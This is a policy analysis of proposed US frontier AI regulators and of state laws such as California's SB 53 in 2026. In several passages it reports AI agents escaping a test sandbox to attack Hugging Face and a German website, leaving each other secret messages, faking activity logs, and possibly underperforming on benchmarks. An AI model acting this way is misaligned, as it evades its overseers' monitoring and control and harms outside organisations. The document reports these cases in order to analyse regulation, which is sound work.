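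On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger version in a personal essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. A model would count as "Frontier-class" if it reached set scores on several benchmarks, regardless of how much computing power its training used. Developers would at first submit models for review voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the process worked, a model would have to pass before it could be sold in the United States. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write some that developers had never seen, so that they could not train their models to pass. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories, though this would need an antitrust exemption from Congress.

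Three days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. According to the story, which Claims Journal carried as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan and President Trump had not yet seen it. Officials wanted to calm Wall Street's fears of AI hacking and developers' anger at that summer's improvised restrictions. It was unclear which tests the regulator would run, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do.

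| Proposal | Who is covered | Supervisor | Who pays | Before a model's release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, April | Companies above limits such as compute, revenue and research spending | A new agency | Member companies | Tests that the body requires |
| Google, June | Frontier developers, at first those above 10²⁶ training operations | Commerce, Treasury or Energy, for example | Industry | The developer attests that it followed its own framework; common standards come later |
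| Hassabis, July | Developers whose models reach set benchmark scores | Federal, agency not named | Mostly industry | Voluntary review, compulsory later |
| Bessent plan, July | Makers of leading models; no threshold reported | SEC | Undecided | Undecided |
| Thomas, July | Developers above 10²⁶ training operations | An expanded federal testing office | A levy on computing providers | Compulsory tests |

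Hassabis's plan drew unusually broad industry support, including praise from Microsoft's Satya Nadella, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted firmer oversight. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes his model as a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the power to block releases from the agency's first day.

### What became of the White House plan

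Officials circulated a draft executive order that called for a self-regulatory organisation for the companies with the most advanced models, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

An executive order could have invited AI developers to join a private self-regulatory body, but only Congress could have required them to. Fortune (2026) called the SEC the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations, but that overlooks FERC's authority over NERC. The SEC's authority also concerns securities, not AI models.

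The White House accord followed in September. At the signing, Amodei said the way to address the risks was "still under discussion". According to Rugaber and colleagues, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise".

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other members are the chairman of the FTC, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The force coordinates federal policy, consults companies and the public, and reports to Trump and Wiles. Clayton used to chair the SEC (Combs, *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*, 2026), and so once supervised FINRA. But the force is made up of officials and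 has no member companies, and Trump's announcement gave it no power to make rules for developers.

The accord resembles the first stage of Google's plan because each signatory promises to hire an outside auditor. But a committee of the signatory's own board evaluates the auditor's reports, while Google's plan would have the auditor report to a body outside the company.

### How Thomas's body would work

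The fullest design is Thomas's second, in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (30 July 2026). It keeps compulsory membership but changes the board, the supervisor and the funding.

Every American company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ operations would have to join. This threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and only a handful of models exceed it. The supervisor would control the threshold, because members could otherwise set it in their own interest, and would later replace it with a test of what models can do. The supervisor could also designate as a member a company that had clearly organized itself to avoid joining.

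Thomas would have the self-regulatory body supervised by an expanded Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models for the government. Thomas prefers CAISI to the SEC, which knows how to oversee such bodies but cannot evaluate a model for cyber or biological threats.

Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. In April, Thomas proposed a seat for each company. Under the current proposal, member companies would instead elect the industry governors, to make it harder for one company to push rules that favour it. A new governor would need majority support from the industry governors and, separately, from the independent ones, so that both groups respect the people chosen.

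If filling a vacant independent seat takes a majority of both the industry and the independent governors, the industry has a veto over the people who are meant to check it. Suppose a board has seven independent and five industry governors, and one independent governor leaves. A replacement needs three of the five industry votes and four of the six independent ones, so three industry governors can keep the seat empty. If a second independent governor leaves, the two sides have five votes each. The statute could prevent this by letting the supervisor fill any seat that stays vacant for more than a few months. It should also require an independent majority, since FINRA is now asking the SEC to let it give up its own, according to Bureaucracy Times.

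The body would draft the safety rules with help from engineers lent by member companies, and the supervisor would have to approve each rule. Thomas expects that without pressure the members would write one acceptable set of rules and stop. The supervisor could therefore demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate. This combines FERC's power to order a standard with the SEC's power to rewrite one, but the supervisor must be willing to use these powers, and FERC was unwilling to use its power after the Texas freeze of 2011.

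A startup that trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would automatically become a member of the self-regulatory body and vote in the next board election. Examiners, separate from the staff who design the tests, would audit how the startup selected its data, trained the model and plans to monitor it. The model would have to pass safety tests before the startup could deploy it, even internally. If the startup disputed a problem the examiners found, the two sides would first try to agree on a fix. If they failed, the startup would get a formal hearing and could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court. The body would impose lighter sanctions, such as extra testing, and the supervisor would handle suspensions and large fines.

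Covering internal models closes a gap that the EU's rules may leave open. That alone would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's models broke out during a test, before any deployment. An audit of how OpenAI isolated its test systems might have prevented it.

Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. A levy on companies that provide computing power would fund the body, and those companies would pass it on to their customers. If, hypothetically, the body employed 300 such engineers and providers sold $300 billion of AI computing a year, a 0.1% levy would cover the engineers' salaries. Because every customer would contribute, no single developer could threaten the budget. The levy would also have to count computing that companies such as Google supply to themselves, or it would fall mostly on developers that rent.

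Until Congress acts, Thomas suggests that the president sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which would protect the companies from antitrust suits. Federal agencies could then limit their AI purchases to developers that followed the body's standards. This would put some pressure on non-signatories that want government contracts, but others could still ignore the body.

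### Foreign firms and open-weight models

Thomas would bind foreign developers to the rules without giving them a vote or a board seat. Foreign nationals cannot get the security clearances needed for sensitive tests, and Congress would not let a Chinese company help write American rules. Foreign companies already list their shares on American exchanges under rules they had no part in writing.

The rules would reach foreign developers through American businesses. Cloud hosts, resellers and companies that build products on a foreign model could not offer it unless the self-regulatory body had certified the version they used. An American cloud company, for example, could not provide a closed Chinese model to a bank until that model had passed. The foreign developer would not have to appear before an American regulator, but it would lose those customers if its model failed.

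This arrangement gives American developers some control over their competitors' access to the market. Independent governors and appeals to the supervisor would help, but letting the supervisor certify foreign models itself would be a simpler protection.

Thomas already gives the supervisor that role for open-weight models. Their developers have little reason to pay for American tests, since they need no permission to post files online. The supervisor would therefore keep a public registry of models that had passed publicly funded tests. If a model failed, anyone who wanted to use it could propose a fix and pay for another test. An American company could deploy only registered models and would have to declare, under penalty, that it had not retrained the model to weaken its safeguards or make it more dangerous. These companies would have no vote in the private body either, but the competitors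 who belong to it would not write their rules.

Google and Hassabis also propose covering foreign models. Google hopes that countries will eventually recognise each other's tests, so that a model that passed in one country would not need to be tested again in another. That could work between the United States and Britain, but extending it to China would take far more trust.

### Where the scheme would leak

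Thomas concedes that no blocking technique will stop a determined user, but argues that businesses account for most use of AI and much of the risk. That answer is reasonable for accidents in a bank or a hospital but much weaker for deliberate misuse, because criminals are among the most determined users. Someone planning a cyberattack could open an account directly with a foreign developer, or download an unregistered model and run it on rented machines abroad.

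The declaration about retraining would mostly catch careless companies. A company that has removed a model's safeguards on purpose can lie, and a regulator would have to test that company's own copy to find out. Ordinary retraining can also weaken safeguards by accident, so an honest company might sign a false declaration. Random tests of deployed copies would help, but there would be many more copies to test than there are developers.

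The compute threshold would also miss some capable models. DeepSeek's V3, which fell below the EU's threshold, would be even further below this one. A company can train a small model on a larger one's answers and gain much of its ability with little compute. Hassabis's benchmarks would identify such models better, although a developer might make its model underperform on them.

Finally, the scheme controls access to the American market, so it would not prevent a laboratory in Hangzhou from losing control of a model it had never offered to Americans.

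### Objections to copying finance

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that self-regulation in finance gradually became federal administration as Congress widened the SEC's control. It says courts would demand close government control of an AI body that could block releases, because its decisions would affect billions of dollars of research. That control would bring the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

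Under Thomas's April proposal, minor rule changes, such as updates to tests, could take effect at once, and the agency could suspend them afterwards. By July, the proposal required the supervisor to approve every new rule first, for constitutional reasons. A statute could set short deadlines for approval, but the body would still lose some of its speed advantage.

The Cato Institute instead proposes chartering several private bodies, each overseen by an agency with expertise in its subject. A body for hacking risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would set the threshold and a minimum standard. Only the government could compel disclosure, suspend a model or bar a company from the market.

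Keeping those powers with the government would remove much of the legal risk, and the same could be done with a single body. Splitting up the testing is harder to defend. A frontier model has cyber, biological and other dangerous abilities, so its developer would deal with several bodies before each release. No existing agency regulates the risk that a model escapes its developer's control. Competing evaluators might also relax their tests to attract developers, a danger the Cato Institute acknowledges.

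Others worry more about industry control than federal control. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us*, published by the progressive Roosevelt Institute, accepts that a self-regulatory body could be one part of AI regulation but never all of it. Steele is concerned that the system would favour a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. The failures of FINRA's predecessor and the SEC support this caution. The proposals for a self-regulatory body are compatible with other laws, such as liability for harm, and would be weaker without them.

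Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy argue in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, that choosing a FINRA-like body is the easy part. They compare industry funding with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated those securities. They doubt that a majority of independent board members is enough, because those members' interests can shift over time.

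Their remedy is to separate three jobs. Neutral funders, not AI companies, would pay for writing the standards. Industry would pay for shared testing tools, and independent organisations, such as the research institute RAND, would carry out the tests. Thomas's levy only partly achieves this separation, because it weakens each company's influence but still uses the industry's money to write the industry's rules.

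Nguyen and colleagues also raise two problems that brokers' regulators never had. A body with early access to every frontier model would be a prime target for spies, and its findings might need to be kept secret. They propose deciding in advance which results to publish, which to share only with the developer and which to classify.

Testing is also immature. A model can change after it passes, and nobody has a settled way to measure its dangers, so one proposal is to certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring before certifying particular models. This is close to Google's plan to audit procedures first, and it makes Hassabis's 30-day review look less reassuring. But an auditor who checked only the process might approve a model with obvious dangers. A developer should have to undergo both process audits and model tests, even if the early test results are uncertain.

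Critics also object to the narrow focus on catastrophe. Tech Policy Press published a complaint that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. Nguyen and colleagues think the public will not trust a body that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality, and would reserve seats for public-interest groups and allied governments. Adding those seats would be sensible, but the body should not take on all those subjects, since writing biological weapons tests gives it no special competence in unemployment.

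Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist on the right, supports a FINRA for AI on condition that it has to justify itself. His Washington Examiner article *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) proposes that any compulsory scheme expire after five years unless Congress renews it. Expiry would limit the damage if the body became a cartel, but it would also give developers a reason to drag out disputes as the deadline approached.

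### Whether a government agency could do the same work

Congress could instead create a well-funded agency, as Amodei's comparison with the FAA suggests. Thomas accepts that such an agency could in theory have every advantage of a private body. Congress could let it pay above civil service salaries, fund it from a levy, shorten its rule-making procedures and put industry experts on its technical committees. But Thomas argues that Congress has never given a government regulator this combination, while it has repeatedly created self-regulatory bodies that have it.

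The reply is right about the package as a whole, but some of its parts are more feasible than the reply suggests. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is funded by fees from those banks and sets its own pay. The board that regulates auditors has similar freedom. Neither pays its staff close to $1 million, but an AI agency might attract some engineers for less, as CAISI already does.

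Thomas's stronger argument is that the president, who can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies, would not be able to dismiss a private body's governors. But that independence would invite constitutional challenges.

The harder problem for Thomas's design is that the private body still needs an expert government agency to supervise it. That agency has to judge technical rules, write its own when the members' rules are inadequate, test open-weight models and punish serious breaches. Without staff who understand frontier models, it cannot credibly threaten to write rules, and developers will in effect regulate themselves. If the agency can hire such people, Congress will have solved much of the hiring problem that was supposed to justify a private body. Thomas proposes the compute levy only for the private body, but part of it should pay for the agency's engineers.

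## State laws that turn company frameworks into legal duties

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (Senate Bill 53) lets each frontier developer write its own safety rules and makes it illegal to break them. California passed the law while officials in Washington were arguing over who should write such rules, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws that start in 2027.

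### How California arrived at SB 53

In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model, include a way to shut it down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the maximum penalty would have been 10% of the cost of the model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. According to Mission Local, eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom calling the bill's concerns "hypothetical".

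Wiener tried again in 2025 with a transparency bill, SB 53, and legislators narrowed that one too. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee reports that amendments removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Assembly passed the amended bill 59 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

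According to the Act's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the major developers had already made publishing a framework an industry best practice, but not all of them were providing reports that were "consistent and sufficient". The legislature therefore concluded that reporting had to be mandatory. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the Act as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability that the state can enforce.

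The Act probably produced few new frameworks at first, because the developers that most clearly met its thresholds had all published one by the end of 2025. It did require those developers to follow the frameworks they had published. Developers that meet the thresholds later must both have a framework and follow it.

### What a large developer must write and do

The Act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning by its developer. A frontier developer is a company that has trained or started to train such a model. It counts as a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates are counted, a big company can't escape the rules by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary.

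A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten matters:

1. using national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices;
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them;
3. applying safeguards based on those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
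5. using outsiders to assess the risks and safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new public report;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure through internal governance that all this happens;
10. managing the risks of its own internal use of its models, including a model that gets round oversight.

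A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

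The ten items are headings, and each developer decides what to write under them. The Act does not set a threshold, prescribe a safeguard or fix the length of a test. Under the fifth heading, a developer could probably write that it hires outside evaluators when it considers them useful. The first heading gives an industry code a little legal weight against companies that did not sign it, because they have to describe how they treat the industry's agreed practices, even if their policy is to mostly ignore them.

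Once a framework exists, the developer has to follow it. It must review the framework at least once a year and may change it at any time. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A developer could therefore drop a safeguard and release a model before disclosing or justifying the change.

Developers must also publish a report on each new model by the day they release it. A large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outsiders were involved. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it proposes. The Act lets developers black out trade secrets and security details in what they publish, but they must explain the omissions and keep the full text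 for five years.

Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, and large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. These prohibitions do not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

California requires frontier AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in January 2027.

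A developer can meet California's incident-reporting duty, but not its duty to have a framework, by following a federal standard. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer that chooses to follow the designated document declares this to the office. From then on, violating the federal standard also violates California law, even if the document is only voluntary guidance.

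Only the attorney general can sue a large developer for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The Act does not specify how to count violations when, for example, a developer skips a promised test and keeps selling the model for a month. If the test would have delayed a release worth $200 million a month, as in an earlier example, even a penalty of $1 million for each of 30 days would cost less than keeping the promise. Under the EU's AI Act, a company with $500 million in sales could face a fine of up to €15 million, and the maximum rises with sales.

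### Three developers

Suppose developer A has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and had revenue of $5 billion last year. Developer B, a startup, has trained one with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and had revenue of $100 million. Developer C trained its largest model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and had revenue of $50 million.

| Duty under SB 53 | A: above both thresholds | B: above the compute threshold only | C: below both |
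|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and follow it | Yes | No | No |
| Publish a report with each new model | Yes, with risk assessments and their results | Yes, but only basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses | No |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Yes | No | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes | No |
| Avoid misleading statements | About risks and about following the framework | About risks | No |
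| Protect whistleblowers | Yes, and run an anonymous internal channel | Yes | No |
| Penalty of up to $1 million per violation | Yes | No | No |

B has trained a model nearly as large as A's but does not need a safety plan. It must report a disaster within 15 days, but the Act sets no fine for failing to do so because its penalty clause covers only large developers. California's attorney general could still sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that break another law. An employee who worked on safety and lost a job for reporting a danger could also sue B.

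Revenue is a poor measure of what a laboratory can do. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing would be in B's position. The revenue count also lags by up to a year. If B's revenue passed $500 million in February 2027, B would not become a large developer until January 2028, and it might have released several models by then.

C has no duties under the Act, and a company with billions in revenue would have none either if it trained only smaller models. The legislature accepted this gap to spare smaller companies, though it acknowledged in its findings that models behind the frontier may become dangerous and need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend whether to change the definitions. It must consider whether outsiders can verify that a company is covered, which they often cannot do now.

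The Act does not exempt foreign companies, but a California court can hear a case against one only if there is some connection with the state. Alibaba has published no framework, and its revenue is far above $500 million. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and the state has no register of covered developers.

SB 53 therefore requires every company like A to have a framework, so these companies can no longer avoid one by declining to sign a voluntary commitment. A company's competitors still have no say in what its framework contains.

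### The cost of being precise

Suppose two large developers both release a model without any outside testing. One had promised in its framework to give outside evaluators four weeks with every new model, so it has broken the law. The other had written that it consults outside experts where appropriate, so it probably hasn't, although it did the same thing and its promise was worth less to the public.

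A lawyer advising either company would suggest the second wording. Before 2026, a vague framework mainly made it harder for outsiders to check whether a company had kept its commitments. Under SB 53, it also reduces the company's legal risk.

Developers also have reasons to avoid vague frameworks. A framework has to describe how the developer approaches each of the ten matters, and the attorney general could argue that a few empty phrases do not meet that requirement. The Act's findings call for "standardized, and objective reporting", which would support that argument. Developers that signed the EU code also have to give the AI Office a detailed framework, so writing a vague one for California saves them less work. A company that sells to banks or governments may also want a framework that a careful buyer would respect.

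Nobody has settled how much detail is enough. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists this among the choices California faces in implementing the Act, along with which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports. Ziosi defends the Act's basic method, in which companies design their own practices and public bodies check the results, arguing that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules. Ziosi expects the evidence from SB 53 to inform stricter policies later.

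Checking compliance is the weaker part of California's SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the Act provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the Act "foundational but limited". As a modest remedy, the state could publish examples of an adequate answer under each heading of a framework, which would leave developers free to choose their methods but make it harder to give empty answers.

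### Frameworks since January 2026

Anthropic weakened its pause pledge in February, the best-known change to a framework since the Act took effect. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted in July that three other leading laboratories had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

SB 53 allowed all of this, though it no longer lets a developer loosen its framework silently, and Anthropic's public explanation is roughly what the Act requires. But Anthropic had published its revisions and reasons before the law existed, so the explanation is weak evidence that the law works. It would be stronger evidence if a developer that used to change its rules quietly began to justify the changes.

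The Act may have encouraged some companies to loosen their frameworks, because a company that might not keep a promise now has a legal reason to remove it before breaking it. Removal has some benefit, since the public learns which promises the company was unwilling to be held to. But Anthropic gave competition as its reason, and there is no good evidence that legal risk drove the changes at the other three companies.

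### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came five weeks after the Act took effect and was about the wording of a framework. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework.

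The framework calls for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The company called its own wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were needed only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had explained this reading in the safety report released with the model.

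OpenAI concluded from indirect tests and the judgement of its internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks of independent work. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

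The Act's good-faith exception applies to misleading statements, not to breaches of a framework, so a sincere misreading would not excuse OpenAI if the safeguards were compulsory. The Act requires OpenAI to follow the framework itself, and OpenAI put its clarification in a different document. If the clarification materially changed the rule, OpenAI had to publish a modified framework with a justification. The Act does not specify whose reading prevails when the wording is unclear. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, which would favour the Midas Project, but they tend to read laws that impose penalties narrowly, which would favour OpenAI.

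If OpenAI's reading prevailed because the text was ambiguous, other developers would learn that they could use ambiguity as a defence. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because the law requires so little. A developer need only adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it, and make any changes openly.

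### The hack that nobody had to report

OpenAI itself publicly disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face in July. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

The Act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury;
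- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Nobody died in the attack, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the first three do not apply. The fourth may apply. It excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and KQED describes the Act as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. According to Mission Local, METR's investigators found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The investigators published this in late August, after Snow had spoken.

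The state could still reasonably conclude that the deception did not show a materially higher risk of a catastrophe of the scale the Act covers, but the developer makes that judgement first, and only the developer has the evidence. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the Act was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

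The duty to report incidents and the duty to follow a framework are separate, so an incident that needs no report can still reveal a breach. The tenth heading covers models that evade oversight during internal use. If a developer's framework promised to monitor such models constantly and the developer did not, the attorney general could seek a penalty even if nobody was hurt.

OpenAI later asked California to close part of the gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes the proposal, which OpenAI published in August, in the last days of the legislative session. The proposal would extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation and make developers monitor them for conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but not obviously the agents that hijacked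 a German website in May, unless confidential information was at risk. It would not cover an attack on OpenAI's own systems, because no other company would be involved. A better rule would include breakouts that stay inside the laboratory, because they are the best early warning a regulator could get.

### California v. OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack that lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. It alleges that OpenAI had removed the models' safeguards for testing, missed weeks of signs that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only from Hugging Face. OpenAI had admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

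*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the Unfair Competition Law. The caption of the complaint cites the statutes behind those two claims, but SB 53 appears in neither the caption nor the introduction. SB 53 could still play a role, because a claim under the Unfair Competition Law can be based on a breach of another statute. The introduction includes the allegation that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which would be a breach of SB 53 if the policies were part of its published framework.

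The two older laws would reach developers B and C because neither law depends on computing power or revenue. Unfair competition penalties are at most $2,500 per violation, but courts have often counted one violation for each person who received a misleading claim. Counted that way, a claim received by 400 people could bring $1 million in penalties, the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. Nuisance law lets a court order a company to end a danger to the public and pay to clean it up. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld an order that made former manufacturers of lead paint pay to remove it from old houses.

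Lead paint was still on the walls, but OpenAI can argue that the July attack is over. The attorney general's list of 80 incidents helps counter that argument because it suggests a continuing danger. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, objected that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. That is a fair criticism of relying on lawsuits, which punish one company after an accident and leave its competitors to guess what precautions would have been enough. A judge could order OpenAI to isolate its tests better, but the order would not bind Anthropic or Meta, which have also disclosed breakouts.

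The attorney general alleges in the suit that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If SB 53 had required a report on each of the 80 incidents, the state would have had basic facts about them without a subpoena.

### The free-speech challenge in xAI v. Bonta

xAI has attacked a different California disclosure law with arguments that could reach SB 53. Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a general summary of the data they trained their systems on, including where it came from and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued Bonta on 29 December 2025, three days before the duty began.

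One of xAI's claims against AB2013 is that the law takes trade secrets without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published training data summaries without apparent difficulty, so xAI would have to show that its own summary must reveal more than theirs did. SB 53 is less vulnerable to this claim because it lets developers redact trade secrets.

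The other claim is that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. Courts normally uphold a requirement that businesses disclose information if the information is "purely factual" and uncontroversial and the requirement is reasonable. This lenient test comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisement. xAI wants courts to limit it to rules that prevent deceptive advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale. Other disclosure laws would then have to meet a much stricter standard. Sokhansanj warns that this would endanger SB 53 and New York's law, as well as ordinary disclosure rules in finance, health and the environment.

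On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013, California's law requiring AI developers to disclose information about their training data. He found that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood (MLex, 2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises a brief defending the law, which argues that the public needs this information about systems that a few companies control. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that xAI asked the appeal judges on 18 November to reverse Bernal's decision and that they had published no ruling ten days later.

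Even under the lenient test, some parts of SB 53 are easier to defend than others. A model's release date, its supported languages, and whether an outsider tested it are plain facts. But a framework contains a developer's opinions about which abilities are dangerous and how much protection is enough, and the Act makes the developer justify any material change to it. Those duties are closer to the reporting rules for social media companies that the Ninth Circuit blocked in 2024. California can reply that SB 53 does not require a developer to take any particular view, and that the framework describes what the company itself does.

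If a court struck down the duty to publish a framework, a developer could withdraw its framework, and the duty to follow it would then have little effect. The developer would be back where it was before 2026, bound only by its voluntary promises. A law that required a specific safety test would be less vulnerable to such a challenge because it regulates conduct. SB 53 could therefore be harder to defend in court than a stricter law, although its mildness made it easier to pass.

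### New York's and Illinois's versions

New York's legislature passed a stricter law than California's, then dropped most of the stricter provisions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have banned releasing any model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It would have covered any company that had spent more than $100 million on computing power, whatever its revenue, including developer B if B had spent that much. Penalties would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

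Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended version drops the ban on risky releases and follows California's model of published frameworks and a $500 million revenue threshold. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

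New York has also opened a register of large frontier developers, run by a new office in the state's financial regulator. The office's staff are responsible for noticing which companies are missing from the register, whereas California has to find out for itself which companies are covered. The register still depends on companies to report honestly that they have crossed the threshold. New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents is useful mainly for serious incidents that spread quickly, and it does not apply to incidents outside the law's definition.

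Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. California has twice considered requiring such audits, but Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and legislators later removed the requirement from SB 53.

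An auditor with access to a company's records could have answered the question about GPT-5.3-Codex, or at least established which tests OpenAI ran and what its staff thought the framework meant. An auditor could also find a breach that no employee reports. But a vague framework is easy to comply with, so annual audits would give companies more reason to write vague ones unless the auditor could also criticise the framework itself. The choice of auditor also matters, since the Gujarat factories got flattering reports from auditors they had picked and paid. California's criteria for independent verifiers are due in January 2028, when the Illinois requirement starts, and could help both states tell serious auditors from lenient ones.

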